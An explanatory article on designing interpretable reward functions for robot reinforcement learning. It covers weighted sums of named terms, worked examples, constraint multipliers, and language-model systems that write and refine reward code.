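# Interpretable rewards for robot learning: named terms, weights and language-model proposals

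## Rewards as weighted sums of named terms

In reinforcement learning, a robot acts, a reward function scores the outcome, and a learning algorithm adjusts the robot's behaviour to raise future scores. Robot engineers commonly write the reward function as a weighted sum. They choose several things that matter about the task, measure each one, multiply each measurement by a weight that sets its importance, and add the results. Such a reward is interpretable, at least to begin with, because its parts have names and a person can trace a score back to them. Engineers still write some of these sums by hand, but language models can also produce reward code, and other methods infer the weights from demonstrations or people's preferences.

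### States, actions and returns

In an invented example, a robot arm has to carry a full cup of water to a shelf. The state, s, at any moment consists of the arm's joint angles and speeds, the cup's position and tilt, and the amount of water left. Each of these measured properties is a feature. The arm then takes an action, a, which here is a set of motor torques. The policy, π, is the learned rule that picks the action. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes policies that fix one action for each state, π(s) = a, from policies that give every action a probability, π(a|s).

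After each action the reward function returns a number, R(s,a). Training does not aim at the largest number on the next step. It aims at the largest return, which is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later rewards discounted:

return = Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t), for t = 0, 1, 2, …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its undiscounted value when γ = 0.99, and for almost nothing when γ = 0.9.

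The Q-value joins the two ideas. It is the return to expect after taking action a in state s and then following the policy:

Q^π(s,a) = E[ Σ γ^t R(s_t, a_t) ], starting from s_0 = s and a_0 = a

Here E stands for the average over all possible random outcomes. Jerking the cup forward can earn a high immediate reward but have a low Q-value, because the water will spill half a second later.

### The sum and its parts

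MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues, in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, write the reward function as

R(s,a) = Σ w_i R_i(s,a), for i = 1 to m

Each R_i is a reward term (many papers call it a component), each w_i is its weight, and the product w_i R_i is the term's contribution to the total. The formula is linear only in how it combines the terms. A single term can be any non-linear function of the state. For example, it might stay at zero until the cup tilts past twenty degrees and then fall steeply. The benchmark tasks in MacGlashan and colleagues' experiments all had rewards that were already weighted sums of this kind. To express a dependence between terms, such as "progress counts only while the cup is full", the designer has to write the combination as a term of its own. This is always possible, but the new term is harder to read than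 either of the two it replaces.

The reward for the arm with the cup has three terms. Progress is the distance gained towards the shelf, spill penalizes lost water, and effort penalizes squared motor torque. The table gives invented weights and two possible steps, one brisk and one gentle.

| Term | Measurement | Weight | Brisk step: value, contribution | Gentle step: value, contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
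| Progress | metres gained | 100 | 0.02, +2.0 | 0.01, +1.0 |
| Spill | minus millilitres lost | 2 | −0.3, −0.6 | 0, 0 |
| Effort | minus summed squared torque | 0.01 | −40, −0.4 | −15, −0.15 |
| Total | | | +1.0 | +0.85 |

The brisk step scores higher than the gentle one, but the brisk trip may not have the higher return. Suppose the shelf is one metre away, every step of a trip is alike, and the rewards stop when the cup arrives. The brisk trip takes 50 steps and the gentle trip takes 100. Without discounting, the brisk trip returns 50 and the gentle trip 85. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the returns are about 39.5 and 53.9, so the gentle trip still has the higher return. With γ = 0.9, they are about 9.9 and 8.5, so the brisk trip now has the higher return even though it spills 15 millilitres of water on the floor and the terms and weights are unchanged.

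Real rewards have the same form and usually more terms. For Lunar Lander, a standard simulated task of landing a spacecraft on a pad, MacGlashan and colleagues list nine: one for landing, one for crashing, two for engine use, and five that guide the craft's angle, position, velocity and two legs. Their walking robot has four: forward progress, falling, a penalty on actions, and head movement. *Space Robotics Bench* (2025), a set of simulated tasks for robots beyond Earth, gives each task a weighted sum in which some terms reward progress and others penalise unsafe or wasteful behaviour. *Human-to-Robot Interaction* (2026) does the same for a robot arm, then rescales the total by a factor of 10 to keep training stable.

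Multiplying every weight by the same positive number does not change how the reward ranks behaviours, so the better trip still scores higher. The ranking depends only on the ratios between weights. *SUN* (2026), a system in which a language model adjusts the weights during robot training, makes this explicit by dividing the reward by the sum of the weights and having the model tune only their relative sizes.

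### Sparse rewards, dense rewards and the task metric

A sparse reward is zero almost everywhere. Usually the robot gets 1 when it completes the task and 0 otherwise. A dense reward gives feedback at most steps, and typically includes a term like the cup's progress term. *RDA* (2026), which uses a language model to design rewards, compares its results with both kinds. Its sparse baseline is the plain success signal, which it treats as a lower bound. Its dense baselines are rewards that benchmark developers wrote by hand. In ManiSkill's manipulation tasks, these rewards combine distance to the goal with a bonus for success. In HumanoidBench, they include terms for object tracking, balance and nearness to the goal.

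Dense rewards are useful because an untrained arm moving at random will almost never set a cup upright on a shelf, and a learning algorithm that receives only zero rewards has nothing to improve on. The progress term rewards even the first small, useful movement. But dense rewards also give the designer several ways to go wrong. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, points out that every term creates an incentive, and that a wrong sign, poor scaling or a forgotten failure condition can produce high returns without success at the task.

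Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) wrote in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that practitioners rarely use sparse rewards, while *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) cites a long list of recent robotics work that uses only sparse rewards. Both can be right, because much of the newer work fine-tunes large pretrained policies, and a policy that already succeeds occasionally will sometimes receive the reward for success. In those cases the reward has only one term. Named terms matter in the many other cases, where someone has to give the robot more guidance than success or failure.

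Whichever kind of reward trains the robot, its designer needs a separate task metric to judge the result. Booth and colleagues define this metric as a function M that takes a whole trajectory, the record of states and actions in one run, and returns a measure of how well the task went. For the cup, a run counts as a delivery if the cup ends upright on the shelf with no more than 10 millilitres lost, and the metric over many runs is the share of cups delivered. The brisk trip always fails this test, even under the discount factor that gives it the higher return, so an engineer who watched only the return would wrongly conclude that the arm was well trained. Lee therefore recommends tracking success, constraint violations and the individual terms as well as the total.

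### Three senses of "interpretable"

The word covers at least three different achievements, and evidence for one of them is often weak evidence for the others.

At a minimum, a person can read a named term. "Spill" is meant to measure lost water, and anyone can check whether its formula does. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, devised eight simple sanity checks for reward functions, ran them on published rewards for self-driving cars, and found flaws in almost all of them. Such checks require a reward that somebody has written down. Legibility also helps when a robot tries to infer a person's reward function through interaction. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) argues that people teach such a robot better once they can see where its inference has gaps.

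The size of a term's contribution depends on its weight as well as on what the arm does, so a contribution of +2.0 from progress does not by itself show that the cup is close to its goal. *SUN* instructs its language model not to treat the weighted size of a reward as evidence of closeness to the goal.

In a more demanding sense, a reward is interpretable if a person can predict how changing a term or weight will alter behaviour. If the weight on spill is doubled, a reader will probably expect the arm to carry the cup more gently, but the arm could also avoid spills by never picking up the cup. Booth and colleagues have direct evidence that such predictions are hard. They asked 30 experts in reinforcement learning to train an agent in a small gridworld where it had to find water and food and stay fed for as many steps as possible. The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination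 of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Such a reward is very easy to read, yet 53 per cent of the experts wrote one whose optimal policy departed from the task.

As in the cup arithmetic, the reason appears to be that the experts tended to ask how good each situation was, whereas the algorithm adds up discounted rewards over a whole run. In separate computer experiments on the same kind of gridworld, Booth and colleagues varied the discount factor, the learning rate and the algorithm, and ranked reward functions by how well the resulting agents did on the task metric. The rankings were largely uncorrelated across settings. Predicting a robot's behaviour therefore requires knowing how it will learn from the terms and weights, as well as the terms and weights themselves. Practitioners seem to have accepted this. Of the 24 whom Booth and colleagues surveyed, 92 per cent had arrived at their latest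 reward function by trial and error.

The remaining sense is whether the term reflects what drives the trained policy's decisions. A term can contribute a lot without affecting those decisions much. Holding a full cup against gravity takes torque whatever the arm does next, so much of the effort penalty is the same for every available action and cannot favour one over another. MacGlashan and colleagues describe a term that adds a large but almost uniform amount to the Q-value across actions. Such a term has little influence, which they measure by how much removing the term would alter the policy's preferred change of action.

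A reward can be easy to read and still do little to help people predict or influence the robot's behavior. Experiments with people are needed to test whether they gain real understanding from it, and these are scarce. Saulières reviewed 238 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, of which 55 included a user study.

### Three ways to split a reward

The three terms in the cup example split the reward by criterion, with one each for reaching the goal, keeping the water in the cup and saving energy. All three apply at every step. Splitting by criterion is the most common approach and often the easiest, since the terms may already be in the code. *TalkToAgent* (2025), a system that uses language models to explain trained controllers, has a model rewrite the Python code of an existing reward so that it returns a list of named parts instead of one number.

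Designers can also divide a reward by the stages of the task. An arm placing a cup on a shelf must grasp the cup, lift it, carry it and set it down, and different things matter at each stage. For example, the arm must keep its grip while lifting and let go only once the cup is on the shelf. The training set-up in *SUN* gives each stage its own terms and weights, which shows that designers can split a reward by stage and by criterion at once.

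Both divisions apply to the reward at the moment it arrives, but expected future reward can be divided too. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the Q-value is also a weighted sum, with one component Q-value for each term. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) draws these components as a row of bars for each action, so that a viewer of a strategy game can see how much damage to enemies and to allies the agent expects from a move. An ordinary Q-value mixes the positive and negative factors behind a decision into one figure, as *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) notes. For the cup, a fast carry with an expected spill and a slow carry with none might have the same Q-value, but their component Q-values would differ.

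### Why a single score is hard to oversee

The main alternative to a sum of named terms is a learned evaluator, a neural network that watches the robot and outputs a score. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) surveyed 114 such methods and found that the same kind of score can represent resemblance to a task description, progress, a preference or an expected return. They then tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best final scores ranked whole runs well enough to choose among them, but step-by-step scores followed the general course of a run more closely than the actual state of the task. No evaluator gave any signal when the camera view needed to judge that state was missing.

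This would not have been caught by the common check of whether scores rise in the right order over a successful demonstration. A dummy scorer that used only elapsed time got a perfect mark on that check, ahead of every real evaluator. With the cup-carrying arm, such a score could rise steadily even as the cup emptied.

Named terms alone do not fix this. A spill term is only as accurate as the sensor that measures the water, and Liang and colleagues compared learned evaluators with one another, so their results do not show that a hand-written sum would have done better. But the sum does help an inspector locate a fault. If there is water on the floor and the logged spill contribution is zero, the fault is in the spill term, its weight or its sensor.

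## Terms and weights chosen by engineers

Hand-written rewards for walking robots often have many terms, because engineers tend to write one for each way a robot can walk badly, such as falling, stamping, dragging a foot or draining its battery. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues note in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) that humanoid rewards have often had more than 20 terms.

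### A walking reward in full

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, trained BRUCE, a 70-centimetre humanoid, to walk at a commanded speed. They adapted their reward from an open-source one and published all twelve terms. In the table, e is the error in the quantity named.

| Term | Value at each step | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Walking speed | exp(−10e²) | 1.2 |
| Turning speed | exp(−10e²) | 1.1 |
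| Contact schedule | share of feet on or off the ground when the gait clock requires it | 1.2 |
| Foot air time | seconds a foot spent in the air, up to 0.5, counted on contact | 1.0 |
| Foot clearance | number of swinging feet within 1 cm of a 3 cm target height | 1.0 |
| Upright body | average of two exponential scores for tilt | 1.0 |
| Default joint position | exp(−100e²) | 0.5 |
| Body height | exp(−100e²), target 0.45 m | 0.2 |
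| Self-collision | number of self-collisions | −1.0 |
| Foot sliding | square root of the speed of each foot in contact | −0.05 |
| Contact force | newtons above 50 on each foot | −0.01 |
| Action smoothness | squared changes in the action, plus a little for its size | −0.002 |

A reader can check much of this directly. BRUCE weighs 4.8 kilograms, or about 47 newtons, so it can stand on one foot without a contact-force penalty, while a stamp of 70 newtons is penalized by 0.2. Only the two speed terms measure whether the robot follows its commands, and most of the others describe how it should walk.

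Engineers tend to add reward terms to correct faults they saw in earlier policies. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) used nine terms for the four-legged robot ANYmal: two for following commanded velocities, one for longer steps, and six penalties. Simulating 4,096 robots at once cut training to under 20 minutes and made it practical to try many settings. The policies still often dragged a leg or held the body too high or too low, and the engineers had to tune the weights before they could move a policy to the real robot. When they switched to the two-legged robot Cassie, they had to add a term for standing on one foot.

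Seo and colleagues instead added a term only when training needed it, and used fewer than ten in total. Nearly the same list worked for two humanoids. Training took 15 minutes, and they then ran the trained policies on the real robots. Having fewer terms means fewer weights to tune, though their recipe also raises the penalty weights as training goes on.

### Penalties, kernels, bonuses and gates

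The simplest term is a linear penalty, which grows in proportion to the amount measured, so spilling twice as much water doubles the penalty. Engineers often square the measurement instead, as with the cup-carrying arm's effort term. Doubling a joint's torque then quadruples its penalty, which favors spreading work across the joints. If penalties outweigh everything else, every further step lowers the return, and a robot whose run stops when it falls can get a higher return by falling early. A fixed reward for each step survived offsets this, and *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) includes one with a weight of 1.

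Terms for following a target usually use an exponential kernel, exp(−ke²), where e is the error. The kernel equals 1 when the error is zero and falls towards 0 as the error grows, so one very bad measurement cannot outweigh the other terms. The number k matters as much as the weight. If BRUCE is commanded to walk at 0.1 metres per second and stands still, its error is 0.1. With k = 10, exp(−10 × 0.1²) is about 0.90, so BRUCE gets 90 per cent of the reward for walking speed without moving. BRUCE did learn to walk at the right speed, presumably in part because the foot terms reward stepping.

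*STRIDE* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026), a method for training humanoids on very little data, avoids the problem by dividing the speed error by the commanded speed. Under its kernel, a robot that stands still when commanded to move at full speed receives about 2 per cent of the maximum speed reward. Bohlinger and Peters have tested the reward only in simulation.

A success bonus depends on an event, such as the cup coming to rest upright on the shelf. The designer has to specify how often the robot can receive it. If the arm gets 50 points for every placement, it can lift the cup and set it down again for another 50. Penalties can also depend on events, and they can be very large. *Multi-Domain Motion Embedding* (2025), in its reward for a four-legged robot, gives ending a run early a weight of −1,000 and joint acceleration a weight of −0.0000004.

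Gates switch a term on or off by multiplying it by 1 or 0. BRUCE's sliding penalty applies only to a foot that is touching the ground, since a swinging foot has to move. *FORGE* (2026) rewards a humanoid for keeping both feet down when the commanded speed is near zero. For the cup, an engineer might reward opening the gripper only once the cup is resting on the shelf. A gate makes the designer's intention easy to read, but it can leave the learning algorithm with little information about how to improve. BRUCE's clearance term gives no reward to a swinging foot 5 centimetres up or to one that barely leaves the floor, so the score does not show which foot needs to rise further.

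### Why a weight is not a measure of importance

It is tempting to read a column of weights as a list of priorities. Suppose an engineer gives the arm's reward a new set of weights, and one step produces these numbers:

| Term | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 0.05 | 1 | +0.05 |
| Spill | −0.01 | 2 | −0.02 |
| Effort | −4 | 0.01 | −0.04 |

Effort has the smallest weight, but it subtracts twice as much from the total as spill does. It also pushes the total below zero, to −0.01, for a step that moved the cup forward.

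Suppose the engineer instead measures effort as a fraction of the arm's maximum, which is 400 in the old units. The value becomes −0.01, and the weight has to rise to 4 to keep the contribution at −0.04. Effort now has the largest weight of the three, but the arm will learn the same behavior as before.

Published rewards scale their terms differently. Rudin and colleagues put a weight of 0.00002 on the sum of squared joint torques. *SSR* (2026), a system for humanoid walking, divides each torque by the joint's maximum before squaring and averaging, and uses a weight of 0.6. That weight is 30,000 times larger, but because the terms are scaled differently, this doesn't mean SSR's designers cared more about torque. Scaled terms are easier to interpret. For example, a robot using half of every joint's maximum torque loses 0.6 × 0.25, or 0.15, which readers can calculate without knowing how strong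 the motors are.

Weights can also mislead when only some of them are scaled by the length of a time step. Engineers often scale the weights of continuous terms this way so that a robot making 100 decisions a second does not collect twice as much reward as one making 50. Bohlinger and Peters do this for every term except falling. Their weights are 10 for acceleration, 5 for holding speed and 2 for a fall. Each step lasts a fiftieth of a second, so holding speed perfectly earns 0.1 per step, and one fall cancels the reward from 20 such steps, even though falling has the smallest weight of the three. To compare terms, an engineer needs their contributions over whole runs.

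### Tuning by trial and error

Booth and colleagues watched 30 experts choose such numbers in their food-and-water gridworld, where the agent became thirsty at random and could eat only when it was not thirsty. The experts came from four US research universities. Most were doctoral students, and the rest were master's students, advanced undergraduates and one postdoctoral researcher. Each had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings, and could earn a $10 bonus if their agent ranked in the top ten.

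When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83 per cent of the experts' rewards had an optimal policy that did the task properly. Most of the rewards that failed did so only when food and water were in opposite corners. One participant assigned +1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty, +0.3 to being only hungry, −0.35 to being only thirsty and −1 to being both. Each number is a sensible grade for its situation, but the optimal policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink indefinitely, which earns 0.3 at nearly every step. Most participants (83 per cent) graded situations this way, and only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up over time.

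Nearly all of them (97 per cent) also added guidance beyond the task metric, although every available algorithm could learn from the metric alone. Booth and colleagues then looked for overfitting, meaning a reward tuned so closely to one learning set-up that it does badly in others. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layout, 15 had rejected a reward that did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. This is a fairly low bar, since the rejected reward had to do better under only one algorithm.

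The computer experiments are stronger evidence. Across 5,196 reward functions, the rank correlation between results at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 was only 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings. All of these results come from one small gridworld, so the figures may not carry over to robots.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners a harder task, setting the eight reward weights for Lunar Lander. Participants saw 15 pairs of videos and learned which landing in each pair an expert preferred. Each time they changed the weights, they could check whether the new reward gave the preferred landing the higher return. Six also received one overall score for how well the reward agreed with the expert. Agents trained on those six people's rewards reached the landing pad in 63 per cent of attempts, compared with 20 per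 cent for the other five.

With so few participants, the size of the gap is very uncertain. The gap is still striking, because both groups could read every term and weight and see the returns. A score summarizing how the reward ranked whole runs helped participants, but it did not save them much work. Those with the score changed the weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 times for those without it.

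### Checking a reward before training

Knox and colleagues also compare whole runs, but on paper. They reviewed 19 publications on self-driving cars and studied ten of them closely. Four of their eight checks identify definite faults: rewarding how the car drives instead of the outcome, without a safeguard; ranking a worse trip above a better one; tolerating too much risk; and leaving a loophole that a policy can learn to exploit. The other four are warnings: missing considerations, double counting, tuning by trial and error, and an incomplete description of the problem.

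One test of how reward functions rank driving behavior compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions for which the returns could be calculated gave the car that crashed the higher return.

The risk check adds a successful trip and looks for the probability of success, p, at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

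G(parked) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

Here G is the return of a whole trip. The same calculation works for the cup. With the arm's earlier weights of 100 for progress, 2 for spill and 0.01 for effort, and no discounting, a gentle delivery returns 85 and leaving the cup alone returns 0. Dropping a 250-millilitre cup halfway returns 42.5 − 500, or −457.5. Trying to deliver the cup and leaving it alone have the same expected return when the probability of delivery, p, is 0.84, so an arm that drops 15 per cent of its cups scores higher than one that never tries. An engineer might not have guessed that from a weight of 2 on spill, and can now decide whether it is acceptable.

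Even under the strictest of the nine driving rewards, a car could crash about 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States and still be acceptable. Two caveats apply, though neither comes close to explaining a gap that large. One of the nine rewards came from a racing game, where real-world safety doesn't matter, and Knox and colleagues left out discounting even though nearly all the papers trained with it.

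A heavy crash penalty can teach an untrained policy to stay parked, which is a possible argument for a lighter one. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a better policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

Their check for terms that reward a way of behaving rather than an outcome is harder to apply to walking. They found such terms in 13 of the 19 publications, including a penalty for changing lanes, which would discourage a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. BRUCE's reward has many similar terms, but a robot that stamps or drags its feet may damage itself, so its manner of walking is partly an outcome too. The designers can still judge the result separately, and Huang and colleagues reported speed, energy use and resistance to pushes.

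*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive method for validating driving rewards, and notes that some of the eight checks are impractical to do by hand. A few lines of arithmetic are enough to compare two trips, but not to find every loophole.

### Limits in place of weights

Weights become harder to choose as the number of requirements grows. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports a search over reward weights for a task with three behavioural requirements. None of the 343 training runs produced a policy that solved the task and met all three requirements.

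The alternative is to take a requirement out of the sum and state it as a limit. The algorithm then maximizes the return J from the remaining terms, subject to a cost C staying at or below a limit b. For the cup, C could be the average water lost per trip and b could be 10 millilitres. A common way to solve this uses a multiplier, λ, which acts as an adjustable weight:

maximize J − λ(C − b)

after each round: λ ← max(0, λ + β(C − b))

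The step size β controls how fast the multiplier λ changes. Suppose the engineer sets a limit of 10 millilitres lost per trip, λ starts at 0, and β is 0.01. If the arm loses 30 millilitres per trip, it is 20 over the limit, so λ rises by 0.01 × 20 to 0.2. If the arm loses 20 millilitres in the next round, λ rises to 0.3, and if it loses 8 in the round after that, λ drops to 0.28. The algorithm thus finds the weight using the limit the engineer chose. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025) adjusts its multipliers in this way, starting them at zero and keeping them from going negative, to teach a six-legged robot to stand up. *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025) keeps the penalties inside the reward but lets their weights change during training.

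Huang and colleagues used this method to limit BRUCE's energy use. (The update equation they print has the opposite sign, but their text describes a multiplier that rises when the robot uses too much energy.) They first tried an ordinary energy penalty, with nine weights between 0.001 and 0.1. Low weights saved no energy, and high ones made the robot fall. They then tried limits of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 joules per 24-second run. The lowest limit at which the robot still learned to walk reliably in the time allowed was 60 joules, an average of 2.5 watts, which an engineer can compare with the power a battery supplies.

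On the real robot, at about 0.12 metres per second, the policy trained with an energy limit used 1.75 watts on average. The policy trained with an energy penalty used 3.91 watts, and a conventional controller that plans with a model of the robot used 9.12. The gap between the two learned policies was smaller in simulation, at 2.20 against 3.13 watts. The energy limit may not explain the whole gap, because Huang and colleagues also changed left-right symmetry from a fixed penalty to a constraint. Timing may also matter, because the multiplier starts at zero and the robot can begin learning to walk before energy use counts much against it.

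The limit is easier to understand than a weight, but it guarantees less than its wording suggests. Huang and colleagues' formula discounts energy use by a factor of 0.90 at each step, with 100 steps per second, so it mostly counts energy used in the next fraction of a second. The 60-joule limit, however, is a total for the whole run. Engineers still have to measure the robot's power to know whether it complies. They also need a new limit when the task changes, and Huang and colleagues allowed 80 joules for walking at twice the speed.

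When Huang and colleagues increased the number of constraints to five, BRUCE stayed up for much less time in training, and no algorithm they tried met the limit on self-collisions. The added limits were also hard to interpret, because the team took them from the values an earlier policy had reached. The limit on foot sliding, for example, was −528, which is no easier to interpret than a weight.

Limits of this kind also apply to averages, so an arm that spills 20 millilitres on every second trip and nothing on the others meets a limit of 10 millilitres, even though it fails half its deliveries.

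## Terms written by language models

Language models can write the terms, weights and gates that engineers otherwise write by hand. The designer gives the model a description of the task and some of the simulator's code, and the model returns a reward function as a short program. Engineers can read this program, and it runs fast enough to score thousands of simulated robots at once. Doing the same with a large neural network that processes video would take a great deal of computation.

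### The basic loop

For the cup-carrying arm, the description might be "Carry a full cup to the shelf without spilling." The simulator code defines success and lists what the program can measure, such as joint torques and the water level. The language model writes a function that computes progress, spill and effort and multiplies each by a weight. It returns the total and a dictionary that pairs each term's name with its contribution.

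A learning algorithm trains a policy on the total alone, while the simulator logs the dictionary. After training, the language model receives a summary, which might show that the spill contribution stayed at zero and that the arm delivered no cups. The arm probably never lifted the cup, so the language model might add a term for grasping it, and training starts again. Without the dictionary, the language model would receive only a low total, which doesn't show which line to change.

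Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, published several of these programs in full. They told GPT-5 to scale every term to between 0 and 1 before weighting it. For a robot arm that has to plug a charger into a socket, GPT-5 wrote eight terms:

| Term | Value at each step | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper position | closeness of the gripper to the charger | 1.0 |
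| Gripper height | closeness in height alone | 0.3 |
| Gripper angle | match between the gripper's angle and the charger's | 0.5 |
| Grasp | 1 while the gripper holds the charger | 1.5 |
| Socket distance | exp(−d/0.05) while the gripper holds the charger, with d in metres | 2.0 |
| Socket angle | match between the charger's angle and the socket's, while held | 1.0 |
| Steady hold | closeness of the charger to the gripper, while held | 0.5 |
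| Success | 1 once the charger is in the socket | 8.0 |

Because of the scaling, each weight is also the most its term can contribute in one step.

A reader can also spot a weakness in the reward. Success requires the charger to be within 5 millimetres of its goal. At 10 millimetres, the socket-distance term is already at 82 per cent of its maximum, and moving the 5 millimetres closer that success requires adds only 0.17 per step. In a run that Lee and colleagues printed for this task, the arm carried the charger to the socket and hovered there. The logged distance term levelled off at about 0.72 and the success bonus stayed at zero, and GPT-5 concluded that the robot had little incentive to push further. One of its revisions added a steeper term, exp(−d/0.01), with a weight of 2, which adds up to 0.48 more per step over the same 5 millimetres.

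### From a fixed library to free-form code

The earliest of these systems gave the model much less freedom. Yu, Gileadi and colleagues (2023), in *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis*, supplied a fixed library of simple terms, and GPT-4 only chose among them and set their numbers. The reward had the form

R(s,a) = −Σ w_i n_i(r_i(s,a,ψ_i))

Here r_i is the difference between a quantity and its target, such as the robot's body height minus the target height. The settings, such as the target, are in ψ_i, and the function n_i turns the difference into a penalty that is smallest when the difference is zero.

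GPT-4 first described the motion in words by filling in a template with blanks for choices and numbers, then translated the description into calls to the library. An optimizer planned a short sequence of actions that scored well, carried out the first, and planned again from the new state, a method called model predictive control. Since no policy had to be trained, a user could watch the result at once and correct it in words. Yu and colleagues got a simulated four-legged robot to moonwalk with four successive instructions.

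The system reliably handled 90 per cent of 17 simulated tasks, nine for the four-legged robot and eight for an arm with a robotic hand, compared with 50 per cent when GPT-4 instead called ready-made movements. The verbal description helped. Without it, GPT-4's reward for opening a drawer often included a term for the drawer being open but none for moving the hand to the handle. The fixed library kept the system stable, but GPT-4 could not add new terms to it or write a reward that changed over time.

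In *Text2Reward*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2024) described the simulator to GPT-4 as a set of Python classes and let it write reward code without restricting it to a library. They then trained policies on these rewards by reinforcement learning. For pushing a chair to a mark, one program sets part of the reward to −5 whenever the chair leans more than 36 degrees. About 10 per cent of programs failed to run at first, but returning the error messages to GPT-4 cut this to almost none.

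Policies trained on GPT-4's rewards matched or beat those trained on the benchmarks' expert-written rewards on 13 of 17 manipulation tasks. The comparison is fairly demanding because Xie and colleagues tuned the training settings for the expert rewards and did not retune them for GPT-4's. People could also watch a video of the trained policy and ask for changes. For example, GPT-4's reward for "lie down" left a simulated four-legged robot upside down, and one sentence of feedback fixed it. Xie and colleagues gave this feedback themselves, so it isn't clear how well members of the public would do.

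### Searching over whole programs

*Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) uses an automated search instead of a person to revise the reward. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs. The system trains a policy on each and keeps the program that does best on the task metric. GPT-4 then receives that program with a summary, called reward reflection, of how each term's value changed during training, and writes 16 new versions. The search runs for five rounds, so it trains 80 policies.

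Eureka's rewards outperformed expert-written ones on 83 per cent of 29 simulated tasks. Eureka's search selected rewards using the same metric that was used for this comparison. The result therefore shows that GPT-4 and a lot of computing can find rewards that score well, but it provides less evidence about whether the terms in those rewards are sensible.

*A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents CARD, a system meant to reduce the computing spent on training. CARD keeps successful and failed runs from earlier training and rescores them with each new reward. If the successful runs do not usually score higher than the failed ones, CARD skips the training and sends the language model an explanation. Knox and colleagues made similar comparisons on paper for driving rewards. With GPT-4, CARD matched or beat expert-written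 rewards on 10 of 12 manipulation tasks.

CARD compares the average reward per step rather than the return, because successful runs often end early and long failures could otherwise accumulate more reward. This comparison can mislead when success takes longer than failure. In the cup example, the brisk trip spills too much water and earns 1.0 per step, while the gentle trip succeeds and earns 0.85. CARD's test would count this pair against the reward, even though the gentle trip has the higher return at γ = 0.99. The test also covers only behavior that earlier policies produced, so it can miss a loophole that none of them exploited.

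Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, organized the search as a tree. Each node holds a complete reward program, the reasoning behind it and its training results. The system picks a promising node and asks the model for a new program in one of five ways:

- change which terms the program has;
- change its weights;
- combine it with high-scoring programs from elsewhere in the tree;
- reason about the series of changes that led to it;
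- write something unlike the others.

Early on, when most programs score close to zero, the system also uses the model's estimate of how likely a reward is to produce an expert-level policy.

Gao and colleagues scaled scores so that a sparse reward scores 0 and a human-written reward scores 1. Over seven tasks with 80 programs each, RF-Agent averaged 1.70 with GPT-4o-mini and 2.68 with GPT-4o, while Eureka averaged 0.63 and 2.00. Eureka with GPT-4o-mini therefore improved more from switching to GPT-4o than from switching to RF-Agent's tree search.

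### MLREF: keeping terms in a pool

A search over whole programs can throw away good terms. If the model writes an excellent spill term in a program whose progress term is broken, the program scores badly and the search may drop both terms. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead stores individual terms, called modules, in a pool that lasts through the whole search. Each term has a name, a list of inputs, a description in words and Python code.

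DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the language model in the main experiments, first considers what success would look like and which variables the simulator offers. It then describes four to six terms and writes the code for each. It does this three times, giving three versions of the pool. The system builds a reward from each version, trains a policy on it, and reports the results to the model, which can then make four kinds of change:

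- **Add** a new term.
- **Delete** a term that is redundant or harmful.
- **Modify** a term's code while keeping its description.
- **Rewrite** both the code and the description.

Each change comes with a written reason, and the model must keep a term's name when it rewrites the term, so an engineer can follow the term's history from round to round. But "spill" in round eight may then measure something different from "spill" in round two.

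After each round of training, the system merges the three versions by discarding any that scored below the best result so far by more than a set margin and pooling the terms from the rest. If two versions contain a term with the same name, the system keeps the one from the higher-scoring version. If no version remains, it returns to the previous pool and gives the model a description of what failed, so one bad round doesn't ruin the search. However, a good new term is still lost if it first appears in a version that scores badly, so the pool only partly solves the problem that motivated it.

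### How MLREF sets weights

MLREF combines the model's judgement with evidence from training. The model selects terms and proposes weights, which the system scales to add up to 1. Separately, the system measures how closely each term's value tracked task performance during training. It smooths both curves and calculates

c(ℓ) = correlation between the term's value at time t and performance at time t + ℓ

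for lags ℓ from 0 to 10 steps, and keeps the highest figure. The lag allows for the possibility that a term improves first and performance follows. The system repeats the calculation on changes in the two curves over 30 steps and averages the two results.

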